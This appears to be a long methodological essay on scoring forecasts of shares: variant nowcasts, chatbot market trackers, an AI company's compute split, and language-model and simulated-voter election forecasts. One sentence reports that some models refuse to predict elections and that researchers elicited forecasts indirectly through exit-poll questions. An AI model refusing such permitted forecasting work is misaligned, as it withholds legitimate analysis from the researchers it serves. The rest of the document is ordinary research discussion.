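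The evaluator can account for the noise either by adding it to every forecast before scoring or by correcting the score so that its expected value is the same as it would be without noise. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) discusses a class of corrected scores that Ferro proposed in 2017. Adding noise is easier when the evaluator knows how the sample arose, and epidemiologists add noise when they forecast virus variants.

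### The Variant Nowcast Hub

The United States SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub collects weekly estimates of each variant's share of Covid infections. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) describes the hub's rules and its first season, from October 2024 to June 2025. Each Wednesday, teams submit shares for each of the 50 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico, covering every day from 31 days before the deadline to 10 days after it. Teams also estimate past days because laboratories often take weeks to publish their results.

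The parts change as the virus evolves, so the Hub fixes them before every round. Early on Monday, a program lists up to nine *clades*, or branches of the virus's family tree, starting with the most common. Each must account for at least 1% of the genome sequences collected nationally in one of the last three complete weeks. Everything else goes into "other". The Hub doesn't ask teams to predict new clades, because it considers their emergence and naming too random.

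A clade can also split between the forecast and the scoring. In April 2025, some viruses that had counted as clade 24D became 25B. The Hub waits 90 days for late sequences, then assigns each one to the clade it would have had on the day of the forecast. Without this rule, teams would lose points for not predicting a change of labels.

A team can submit a single composition, which should be its mean, or 100 scenarios, or both. The Hub asks for shares of all infections, but it can observe only the viruses that laboratories sequence, and on many days they sequence very few. With three sequences, the observed share of a clade can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A team could score well on such a day only by predicting how many sequences there would be, which is of little interest.

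The Hub therefore waits until it knows the number of sequences, N, for a given state and day. It then uses the multinomial distribution to draw 100 random samples of N sequences from each of a team's 100 scenarios, and compares the resulting 10,000 simulated sets of counts with the actual counts using the energy score. If every scenario gives a clade a 30% share and N is 3, about a third of the simulated samples contain no sequences from that clade, so an actual count of zero worsens the team's score only a little. If N is 300, a count of zero would be almost impossible under the forecast, so the score would be poor.

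The multinomial distribution assumes that each sequence is an independent draw from all infections. But laboratories may sequence an outbreak in one hospital, or collect too few samples from some places. MacArthur and colleagues tell teams that expect such problems to adjust their scenarios. This weakens the Hub's stated target, because a team that believes 30% of infections belong to a clade, but expects laboratories to record 25%, will score better by submitting 25%.

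For point forecasts, the Hub uses the Brier score, treating each sequence as an event whose outcome is its clade. Up to a scaling factor, the average score over a day's sequences equals the squared error on the shares plus a term that depends only on the observed shares. Sampling noise therefore cancels on average, as it does for other Bregman scores.

Another rule keeps teams from gaining an advantage by copying early data. Suppose a clade causes 50% of infections and ten sequences from one day will eventually arrive. Four have arrived so far, and all four belong to that clade. Its expected final share of the ten is 70%, since half of the other six should belong to it. A team that submits 70% will on average beat one that submits the true 50%. The Hub therefore scores only the days from which no sequences were available at the deadline. This removed 9.8% of the days it could have scored,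 and including them did not change the overall findings.

### Five models against a pooled baseline

The Hub's baseline is a regression on the last 50 days of sequences from the whole country, and it gives every state the same forecast. MacArthur and colleagues report each model's score relative to the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

Outside California, no model beat the baseline on the Brier score. The closest, from the University of Massachusetts, effectively tied the baseline, with ratios of 1.003 on the Brier score and 0.99 on the energy score. A transformer model from Los Alamos National Laboratory did consistently worse than the baseline, possibly because its designers built it for forecasts more than two weeks ahead. In California, two models from the state's public health department had Brier ratios of 0.98 and 0.99. They had access to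 state data that were more plentiful and timely than the public data. On the energy score in California, the Massachusetts model had a ratio of 1.01, and one from the University of Georgia had 1.26.

The results varied much more from state to state. The Massachusetts and Georgia models had energy-score ratios of 0.79 and 0.89 in Colorado, but 1.08 and 1.22 in New York. Performance differed most between models in states with few sequences, as chance would produce. Between September 2024 and June 2025, laboratories published 9,220 sequences from California but only one each from Idaho, Maine and Nebraska, too few to tell much about a model's skill in those three states.

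Sparse data also explain why the baseline did so well. Modelling a state separately helps only if the state has enough sequences to show how it differs from the rest of the country. MacArthur and colleagues add that the baseline has done less well in more recent rounds, and that only two teams submitted full distributions for the whole country. The season is therefore better evidence of how hard the problem is than of which method is best.

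Because the Hub computes the energy score on counts, days with more sequences weigh more. Random variation in the counts grows with the square root of the number of sequences, but the count error caused by a wrong forecast share grows in proportion to that number. States with 49% of the population supplied 90% of the sequences, so an overall average mostly reflects those states. This weighting is reasonable for detecting skill but less suitable for a health department that cares equally about everyone's infections.

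Overconfidence is also easier to detect with large samples than with small ones. During the rise of clade 25A in early 2025, all the models with full distributions had ranges that contained too few of the actual shares in California. Coverage was generally better in Illinois and Minnesota, which had fewer sequences, probably partly because the added sampling noise widened the ranges there, regardless of what the team believed about the underlying shares.

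Daily scores may also miss what people want to know. *Retrospective Evaluation of Variant Forecasting Models*, a report on the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, notes that people typically use variant forecasts to answer questions such as whether a variant will become dominant. If a team's scenarios follow each clade from day to day, an evaluator can treat the share of scenarios in which a clade is above 50% by a given date as the team's probability for that outcome, and score it separately.

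### What a market tracker counts

Everybody agrees on what a sample of variants is supposed to measure, but publishers of market shares often measure different things under the same name. For AI chatbots, Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) gives shares of *referrals*, which are visits from links in a chatbot to the more than one million websites that the company monitors. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), from the marketing agency Momentic, uses estimates by the analytics company Similarweb of visits to the chatbots' own websites. The figures below are for April 2026.

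| | Referrals (Statcounter) | Visits (Momentic) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.9% | 54.7% |
| Gemini | 9.0% | 27.4% |
| Perplexity | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| Copilot | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.01% | 4.1% |
| Grok | not counted | 2.8% |

Grok is missing from the first column because it doesn't pass on the information that Statcounter needs. With Grok removed from the second column and the rest rescaled to 100%, the total variation distance between the columns is 29 points. Statcounter's shares moved by 13 points between April 2025 and April 2026. A perfect forecast of the other tracker would thus have been a worse forecast of Statcounter's shares than Statcounter's figures from a year before.

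The trackers also differ on rank and on how fast the market is changing. Perplexity came third by referrals and sixth by visits, probably because it is built around links to sources. A forecast in January 2026 of no change by April would have been off by 4 points on referrals and 11 points on visits. Under a third definition, share of the market for chatbot apps, the company Apptopia estimated ChatGPT's share at 45.3% early in the year (Fortune, 2026), compared with 80.5% of referrals and 64.5% of visits in January.

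A chatbot's share on a referral tracker can rise without any increase in use if the chatbot starts showing more links. For example, in May 2026 ChatGPT began to show brand names in its answers as clickable links. According to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), the proportion of its referrals that went to homepages then rose from under 30% to more than 60%, and total referrals also grew.

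Visit counts depend on similar details. In September 2026, Microsoft began moving Copilot's website to a new address. Momentic found that visits to the old address fell 52% in October, while total visits to both addresses were flat. Counting both also raised Copilot's September share from 0.6% to 0.8%. That is only 0.2 percentage points, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large as correcting ChatGPT's share from 57% to 43%. Momentic leaves out Meta AI and the large Chinese chatbots, and website visits exclude most use of Copilot, which happens inside other Microsoft products.

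Even two publishers of Similarweb's estimates can report slightly different figures. For February 2025, Momentic gives ChatGPT 76.5% of visits, while The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* gives 75.7%.

These differences do not cancel under a Bregman score, because a referral share is not an unbiased estimate of a visit share. A forecasting question should therefore name the tracker, the list of products and the publication date that will settle it. The published figure is then the outcome by definition, so there is no measurement error. The drawback is that forecasters get credit for predicting the tracker's quirks as well as the market.

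### A forecast of one company's compute

AI companies seldom publish how they divide their computing power, so a forecast of that division has no official outcome. AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, came with a supplement about computing power called *Compute Forecast*. In it, Dean (2025) estimated how a leading AI company, modelled on OpenAI, would divide its capacity.

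| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% |
| Synthetic data (training material that models generate) | 20% | 20% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% |
| Research automation (AI systems that help the staff) | 1% | 3% |
| External deployment (serving customers) | 33% | 30% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% |

The only published outcome is much coarser than the forecast. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 compute split at roughly half research and development and half *inference* (running finished models for users). The forecast's first four lines add up to 68% for research and development, and its last two add up to 32% for inference.

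For a baseline, an evaluator can repeat the split from 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing power for research and development that year, and $1.8 billion on inference. Research and development's share was therefore about $5 billion out of $7 billion, or 71%.

| | Research share | Squared error | Aitchison distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast | 68% | 0.065 | 0.53 |
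| Same split as 2024 | 71% | 0.092 | 0.65 |
| Even split | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Dean beats the baseline on both scores. Without rounding, the baseline is 74% and does worse, at 0.111 and 0.72. With only two parts, both scores will usually agree on which forecast is better. An even split, which requires no knowledge of the company, would have been almost exactly right.

Dean also got the direction of change wrong. The forecast had the research share rising from 65% in 2024 to 68% in 2025, while Epoch's figures show it falling from more than 70% to about half. Dean came closer to the outcome by starting from a 2024 estimate that Epoch's later work suggests was too low. A score on levels gives credit for that low starting point, so an evaluator who wants to know whether Dean understood the trend should score the change from 2024 to 2025 instead.

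Dean made this prediction as part of a scenario and labelled this part of the supplement "a best guess not an informed forecast", so it would be unfair to treat it as a confident prediction that failed. Its small win over the baseline is not good evidence of skill either, because this is one question about one company, and Epoch describes the outcome only as roughly even.

The result also depends on how the evaluator measures the outcome. Epoch AI's separate calculation of the cost of running GPT-5, released in 2025, assumes that 40% of OpenAI's computing power goes to inference. OpenAI's accounts suggest yet another figure. TechSpot reports that the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, and that its cost of revenue, which includes inference, was $7.5 billion.

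| Measure of the 2025 outcome | Research share | Dean's squared error | Squared error of the 2024 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's even split | 50% | 0.065 | 0.092 |
| Epoch's assumption for GPT-5 | 60% | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| Company accounts | 72% | 0.003 | 0.00004 |

Dean wins if the research share was below about 70%. Using the accounts reverses the ranking, but they are a poor measure of computing power because research spending also includes items such as salaries. The first two rows are more relevant. The same forecaster wins in both, but Dean's error is five times as large in one as in the other.

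The 2024 baseline is uncertain too. Epoch's figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents spread the cost of research computing over "multiple years", which Epoch took to mean two. The figures also leave out what Microsoft spends on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that including this spending might add about a quarter to OpenAI's 2025 total, which would lower the research share from 50% to 40%. If Microsoft's spending was proportionally as large in 2024, the baseline would fall from 71% to 57% and be closer to the outcome than Dean's 68%. This comparison would be less fair, because Dean's forecast seems to cover only the computing power that OpenAI rents, but a question worded only as "OpenAI's compute" would allow it.

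### Ambiguous categories

We cannot yet score all six of Dean's parts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates one category from another. The investor documents gave $3 billion for training in 2024, which is 44% of Epoch's total and close to Dean's 40%. But *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs that produced OpenAI's released models at about $500 million, or 7% of the total. The rest of the research budget went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other work. Dean's forecast for training could therefore be 4 points too low or 33 points too high, depending on which definition is used.

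The merged comparison also depends on how evaluators classify synthetic data generation. An engineer might call it inference because it means running a finished model. Denain and Wu count it as research and development, the classification used for the 68%. If an evaluator moved synthetic data and research automation to inference, Dean's research share would fall to 45%, and the squared error against an even split would fall from 0.065 to 0.005. That improvement would be much larger than Dean's lead over the baseline.

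Similar problems affect forecasts of a company's share of the world's computing power. Dean forecast that the leading company would have 9% of the global total from July 2025 to February 2026. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, when manufacturers had sold about 20 million in all. That gives OpenAI a share of 8.5%, close to Dean's forecast. But many of the 20 million were still awaiting installation. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and OpenAI's share was 11%. If it takes two, about 12 million were running and the share was 14%.

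Epoch's estimates may not be fully independent of the forecasts either. Dean used earlier Epoch figures on chip efficiency and ownership, and Epoch thanks Dean for feedback on its May 2026 article. This is normal in a small field, and there is no sign that it affected the estimates of OpenAI's split. But the argument that errors cancel holds only if nobody could predict the errors from the forecasts, which is harder to guarantee when forecasters and estimators use the same information.

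### How wide an outcome can be

Epoch also estimates the total computing power that five AI developers were using at the end of 2025, with 90% ranges. Dividing each developer's estimate by the combined total gives its share among the five. The last column shows how far each share moves if that developer's estimate is at the bottom or top of its range and the other four are at their medians.

| | Median (thousands of H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share at either end of the range |
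|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28% | 22–33% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26% | 18–36% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19% | 15–26% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16% | 11–24% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10% | 9–11% |

The highest plausible estimate of Google DeepMind's share is twice the lowest, because Google doesn't say how it divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because most of its chips are in two data centres that outsiders know a lot about.

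Suppose two forecasters agree on every share except that one gives OpenAI 30% and DeepMind 24%, while the other gives the reverse. The first gets the better squared-error score exactly when OpenAI had more computing power than DeepMind. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the chance that OpenAI had more is only about 61%. An evaluator who scored both forecasts against the medians would name a winner without showing how uncertain the result is. It would be more informative to draw several thousand possible outcomes from Epoch's ranges, score both forecasts on each, and report how often each one wins.

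The ranges are roughly symmetric as ratios. DeepMind's upper end is 1.6 times its median, and its median is 1.6 times its lower end. The errors are therefore closer to multiplicative than additive, and each mean is somewhat higher than the median. For squared error, the evaluator should average the shares over the simulated outcomes rather than calculate them from the medians, though shares calculated from the medians are nearly right for the Aitchison distance.

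A 90% range covers only the uncertainties included in the model behind it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the estimate for OpenAI starts from the electrical capacity the company disclosed. A second method, which starts from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, gives almost the same median for the end of 2025 (1.64 million against 1.74 million) but a figure about a third higher for the end of 2024 (506,000 against 384,000). The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's electrical capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on computing in 2025.

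Estimates of a developer's computing power also depend on how it is defined. Epoch includes the capacity that cloud companies use to sell Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for it, but leaves out the capacity that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's. It estimates that this choice could change the figures for these two companies by 10% to 25%. Better data wouldn't settle which definition to use, so anyone who asks for forecasts of these shares has to choose one first.

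## Vote shares: how language models and people have been scored

Elections have official vote counts, so scoring forecasts of vote shares avoids most of the problems of estimated outcomes. Even so, the best-known forecasting platforms rarely score such forecasts. The table covers two benchmarks for AI models, Prophet Arena and ForecastBench, and Metaculus, a website where both people and AI systems post forecasts.

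| Platform | What the forecaster gives | Score | Does it score shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, multiple choice | Probabilities for options, one of which will occur | Log score | No |
| Metaculus, numeric | A distribution for one number | Log score | Yes, one part at a time |
| Prophet Arena | A probability for each yes-or-no market | Brier score | Only as yes-or-no questions, such as "above 30%?" |
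| ForecastBench | A probability for each event | Brier Index | Only as yes-or-no questions |

### What the platforms measure

Metaculus reserves multiple-choice questions for cases where exactly one option will occur, such as who will win a presidential election. The probabilities must sum to 100%, and the score uses only the probability of the option that occurred. Vote shares don't fit this format, because several parties get votes.

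For shares, the site uses groups of numeric questions. *What share of the popular vote will these parties win* (Jgalt, 2023) covered three parties in the British general election of 2024. Labour got 33.7%, the Conservatives 23.7% and Reform UK 14.3%, a total of 71.7%. The group had no question for the other parties. Forecasters answer each question separately, so they can give three distributions whose averages total 110%.

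Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the score for a numeric question as the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome, after adding a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast. A flat forecast over the question's range has a density of about 1, so even a forecast that ruled out the actual result scores only about 4.6 below a flat one. Because of the added density, forecasters can expect to score best by reporting a distribution slightly narrower than they believe, but the distortion is only about 1%.

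Metaculus also limits the density to about 35. A bell curve with that peak has a standard deviation of about 1.1% of the question's range, or 0.6 points if the range runs from 0% to 50%. A forecaster who expects a tiny party to get within 0.3 points of 2% can't enter that forecast on such a question.

In tournaments, Metaculus adds up each forecaster's *peer scores*. A peer score is the forecaster's log score on a question minus the average of everyone else's. Metaculus can change the weight of strongly correlated questions, especially those in a group. Elections need such an adjustment because the parties' shares constrain each other. In a two-party race, one party's share determines the other's, so a forecast for the second party adds no information.

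*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from prediction markets. An event such as "Who will win the championship?" contains one yes-or-no market for each team. The model gives a probability for every market, and the benchmark averages the Brier scores, with market prices as the baseline. The first evaluation covered 1,367 events with 72,136 markets, about 53 per event, so a low average score doesn't necessarily show skill. If exactly one of 50 markets resolves to yes, a forecaster who knows nothing and gives each a 2% chance has an average Brier score of about 0.02.

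According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench also scores probabilities of events, and its questions come from prediction markets and databases. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that ForecastBench's main score since March 2026 has been the Brier Index, which converts the Brier score to a scale from 0% to 100%. Neither source mentions forecasts of shares.

Numeric questions are therefore the closest these platforms come to testing share forecasts. They made up 31% of the 297 scored questions in a spring tournament that Metaculus ran for AI forecasters. Professional forecasters beat the bots on the questions both groups answered, but the tournament covered topics from economics to sports, so its overall result is weak evidence about election forecasting.

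### Getting a share forecast out of a language model

The simplest method is to ask for all the shares at once, but the answer may not sum to 100%. Suppose the outcome is (45, 35, 18, 2)% and a model predicts (45, 35, 18, 10)%, which sums to 108%. The squared error is 64 squared percentage points. Dividing every share by 1.08 brings the total to 100% but raises the error to 72, because it makes the three correct shares wrong. Subtracting two points from each share also brings the total to 100%, and it lowers the error to 48.

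If K shares total s points too much, subtracting s/K from each lowers the total squared error by exactly s²/K, whatever the outcome, but it can push a party on 1% below zero. Dividing each share by the total keeps every share positive and leaves the Aitchison distance unchanged. An evaluator should announce the method in advance or require forecasts to total 100%.

Some models refuse to predict elections. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) got around this by asking them how groups of voters would answer exit polls. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of Trump's voters, 20% of Harris's and 50% of all voters will say life has got worse. These answers imply that Trump gets half the vote. If the model had predicted 85% for all voters, Trump's implied share would be 108%. Many models gave inconsistent answers like these, so the researchers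 constrained the implied shares to be non-negative and sum to 100%.

A model's forecast can also include uncertainty, either as complete scenarios with probabilities or as percentiles for each party. The shares in each scenario can sum to 100%. Separate percentiles have the same weakness as Metaculus's separate lines, because they don't show how the parties' shares move together.

A third method is to ask the same question many times. *Probing LLM World Models* (2025) did this for the Social Democrats' share in each of Germany's 16 states at the 2025 federal election. Combining the answers reduces their randomness, but the medians for each party may again not sum to 100%.

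Each of a model's repeated answers can also be counted as one voter's choice, but the answers agree too closely. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared this approach with asking directly for the percentages. They took 84 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans, and divided respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, which gave 1,680 cases. For each case, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 20 times to answer as a member of the group, and separately asked it once how the whole group divided.

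The main score was a normalized *earth mover's distance*. It compares running totals, as the ranked probability score does, but uses absolute differences instead of squares. On a yes-or-no question, it is the error in the share who said yes. The direct request was closer to the survey than the repeated answers were in 77.3% of cases. Its average distance was 0.09, about 0.11 lower than theirs, and it needed a twentieth as many queries.

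The comparison is slightly unfair to repeated answers, because on an evenly split yes-or-no question even 20 real people picked at random would miss the true share by 0.09 on average. But most of the error came from the answers being too uniform. In many cases all 20 answers were identical, and the standard deviation of the answers was on average 0.42 lower than among real respondents. The direct request overstated the spread by only 0.04. Repeated answers did better in some cases where nearly everyone in the real group agreed.

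The survey's results came out in March 2023, and the model's training data run to October 2023, so Gong and colleagues can't rule out that the data included summaries of the results. They studied opinions on policy, which may be harder or easier to predict than votes.

*Simulated voters* are a more elaborate version of the same idea. Researchers describe a person's age, education, region and so on, ask the model how that person would vote, and add up the answers over a population. The result depends on whether the model names one party or gives probabilities. If it estimates that 60% of retired men in a region vote for party X, naming the most likely party for each man gives X all their votes, whereas probabilities keep X's share at 60%. Researchers can then account for turnout by weighting the probabilities by each person's chance of voting.

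Simulated electorates often differ from real ones in how much their answers vary. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, report in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to give some answers nearly unanimously. The exaggerated group differences may cancel out in national totals if they run in opposite directions, but the errors from nearly unanimous answers would not.

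### Surveys and elections with known results

Most published tests use results that the model could have read during training. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* shows how much this can matter. It gave OpenAI models ten facts, such as age, income and interest in politics, about each of 3,880 respondents to a Czech survey. The models estimated the probability that each person had voted in the 2021 parliamentary election, and gave probabilities for nine party categories.

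The best simulations had a mean absolute error of about 2.5 points, similar to the late polls. Across nine categories, that is a total variation distance of about 11 points, meaning the simulations gave about 11% of the vote to the wrong parties. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 directly for the national result, without simulated voters, its error was only 0.5 points, evidently because it had learned the result in training. As the researchers argue, the simulations were useful for the detail they added about regions and groups of voters.

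A forecast can pick the right winner and still get the vote shares badly wrong. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) simulated three South Korean presidential elections. The simulation picked the right winner each time, but its vote shares were close only in 2022, when the mean absolute error was 2.1 points. In 2025 it gave the winner, Lee Jae-myung, 61.3% instead of his actual 49.4%. In 2017 it gave the winner, Moon Jae-in, 71.3% instead of 41.1%, and Ahn Cheol-soo 0.9% instead of 21.4%.

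A score that counts correctly predicted winners is the same for all three simulations. Relative entropy would score the 2017 simulation very badly, since Ahn's term alone would add 0.47, nearly 90 times forecast A's total score in the running example. The 95% range for Lee's share in 2025 was 59.9% to 62.7%. That range covered only the variation from drawing different simulated voters, not the model's own bias, which was much larger.

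Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, looked for forecasts inside the models instead of in their answers. They tested seven open models on elections in the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, held between 2019 and 2024. Their method has three steps:

1. For each party, train a *probe*, a simple classifier that recognizes the party's positions from the model's internal activity. The positions came from voting-advice websites.
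2. Find the internal components whose effect points in nearly the same direction as the probe, or the opposite one, and keep those that change the model's probability of naming the party.
3. Give the model descriptions of people in ten different wordings, measure how strongly each description activates each party's components, and average the results by group.

Ball and colleagues then checked whether these internal estimates matched election surveys more closely than the model's next-word probabilities did. For unordered characteristics, such as gender, they used the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. This is the square root of the average relative entropy of the two compositions from their midpoint, so it stays finite when a share is zero and doesn't change when the two are swapped. For ordered characteristics, such as age, they used the earth mover's distance.

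The internal estimates often did better, most consistently for age, education and employment in the United States and Britain. They did less well on political orientation in the Netherlands and on attitudes to immigration in Germany. Their advantage was largest for characteristics where the model's stated probabilities were spread over many categories.

The study is weak evidence about forecasting elections. Its main comparison counts wins, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. That comparison also concerns how each party's voters divide by age or education, rather than how votes divide among the parties. The analysis of when the method helps includes only the cases where it did help, and a forecaster can't pick those cases before seeing the survey.

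Memory is less of a problem for the 2024 American election, because six of the seven models came out before it. But Ball and colleagues matched the simulated people to that election's own survey, which a forecaster would not have had in advance. They recommend using the method to supplement surveys, not replace them.

Other researchers train models on some survey answers and predict the rest. In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) used a survey taken after the 2017 German election. They hid some respondents' votes, trained small open models on the others, and compared the predicted and actual vote shares by total variation distance. They also scored the individual predictions, which is a useful check because errors about individuals can cancel out and leave the totals right.

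When the hidden answers were chosen at random, the trained models did about as well as standard statistical methods and better than untrained language models. In a harder test, the models were trained only on students, only on people in Thuringia, or only on the unemployed, and then had to predict everyone's vote. They generally recovered the vote shares better than untrained models, including GPT-4o, and often better than the statistical methods. But untrained GPT-4o did better when the trained models had only 43 people to learn from. These results support using language models to correct a biased survey, which is easier than predicting an election without any interviews.

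### Forecasts made before the result

The 2026 Makerfield by-election in Britain was a fair test of simulated voters because the forecasters published their predictions before the count. Reskilled's *Simulating the Makerfield by-election with LLMs* (2026) asked four models to each act as 42,265 voters whose age, gender, ethnicity and level of household deprivation matched local statistics. The models also received a page of background on the election and a list of the 14 candidates in random order.

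Labour's Andy Burnham won the election, and he also won among the voters simulated by GPT 5.4-mini. Reform UK's candidate, Robert Kenyon, won among those simulated by Gemini 3.1-flash-lite, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek v4-flash. Burnham also finished behind the Greens in the Gemini and Grok simulations. With so many simulated voters, chance would move a share by only about 0.2 points, so the disagreement came almost entirely from the models. People did much better, with Burnham's chance of winning at 94% on the betting market Polymarket on the afternoon of the vote and at 88.3% on Metaculus when it closed the day before.

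GPT 5.4-mini also got the gap of about 9,000 votes between the top two roughly right. But one success among four models is weak evidence of skill, and nobody could have known beforehand which model to trust. All four predicted almost no votes for Restore Britain, which was founded that February and came third. This error might be modest in percentage points, but relative entropy or Aitchison distance would penalize it heavily. Reskilled showed the shares on a chart and reported no such scores.

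Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* is a larger test, covering 14 competitive American races. The researchers drew 1,000 simulated voters per state from a detailed model of the population, adjusted to match the 2024 election results and current party loyalties. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6-sol for each voter's probabilities and froze the forecasts five weeks before the election. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had an interest in the test's outcome.

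The first, second and last rows below are Verasight's figures. The other two follow from them, assuming that all the races were fairly close.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error of the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error towards the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error after removing that average | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
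| Average relative entropy, approximate | 0.0034 | 0.0020 |
| Winners correct | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Polls come first on every line. Squared error and relative entropy were almost certain to give the same ranking, because when two parties each have about half the vote, relative entropy is close to twice the squared error of one party's share. The two scores are much more likely to rank forecasters differently in elections with small parties, such as the one in Makerfield.

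The simulation also made the differences between groups of voters too small, although it usually got their direction right. Chapekis and colleagues instead found differences that were too large. One possible reason is that Verasight took probabilities from the model, which keeps a group from voting as a bloc. The largest errors were among young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024, whose choices are the hardest to predict from past votes and party loyalty. An evaluator should also check whether such a simulation is more accurate than a forecast that simply repeats the 2024 results it was adjusted to.

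Another simulation of the same elections missed in the other direction. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) forecast the vote for the House of Representatives using simulated voters with biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. These voters favoured the Democrats by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The added detail moved the estimate in the direction of the polls, towards the Democrats, but much too far. Voters who received news leaned further towards the Democrats than those who relied on memory, though this difference was very uncertain.

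Polls can differ from the result, and in the Senate races they underestimated the Democrats. The simulation would have beaten the House polling average only if the Democrats had won by more than about 13.7 points, halfway between the two forecasts. If the two parties' shares sum to 100%, the threshold is 13.7 under squared error, relative entropy and Aitchison distance. If the House polls underestimated the Democrats by as much as the Senate polls did, the true margin would be 12.5 points, still closer to the polling average than to the simulation.

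One simulation leaned towards the Republicans and the other towards the Democrats, so an evaluator can't correct simulated voters by subtracting a standard political bias. Jonaitis and colleagues list leftward bias and poorly calibrated uncertainty among the remaining problems.

Statistical forecasters and markets mostly compete on predicting the chance of winning, which doesn't show how well they predicted the vote. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) compares their probabilities for the same elections. Morris runs FiftyPlusOne and co-wrote the Verasight report. The Democrats won both chambers. The table adds the average scores over the two events, and lower is better.

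| | Chance of winning the House | Chance of winning the Senate | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% | 0.017 | 0.120 |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% | 0.022 | 0.128 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% | 0.030 | 0.166 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% | 0.032 | 0.171 |

The order is the same under both scores, but two events that depend on the same national mood can't say much about skill.

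### Scoring rules as training rewards

Developers can train a model with the same scores that evaluators use to judge forecasts. Any strictly proper score rewards honesty on average, so in theory the choice of score should make little difference. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, using GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and yes-or-no questions about news events. They trained five versions on 7,076 questions, changing only the score used as the reward, and tested them on 965 others.

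During training, the model makes eight forecasts for each question. Each forecast's reward is its score minus the average score of the eight, and training makes the better forecasts more likely. The size of the gaps between scores therefore matters, as well as which forecast is best. If an event occurs, a forecast of 5% beats one of 1% by 1.6 under the log score, and a forecast of 50% beats one of 45% by 0.11. The first gap is 15 times the second under the log score, but only 1.5 times the second under the Brier score.

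Besides the log and Brier scores, Turtel and colleagues used the *spherical* score, which divides the probability given to the actual result by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. They also used two *beta* scores: Beta(2,8), which gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8), which gives more weight to errors near 50%. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Lower is better in every column of the table. The last row shows a forecaster who gives every question 28.5%, the proportion that resolved to yes.

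| Reward used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 |
| No forecasting training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 |
| Always 28.5% | 0.2038 | 0.5976 | 0 |

Every reward improved the model, and most of the improvements were much larger than the differences between them. The two leading versions each came first on the score they were trained on, and the rest were in the same order under both scores. The forecaster in the last row was perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any particular question, so calibration error isn't enough to rank forecasters.

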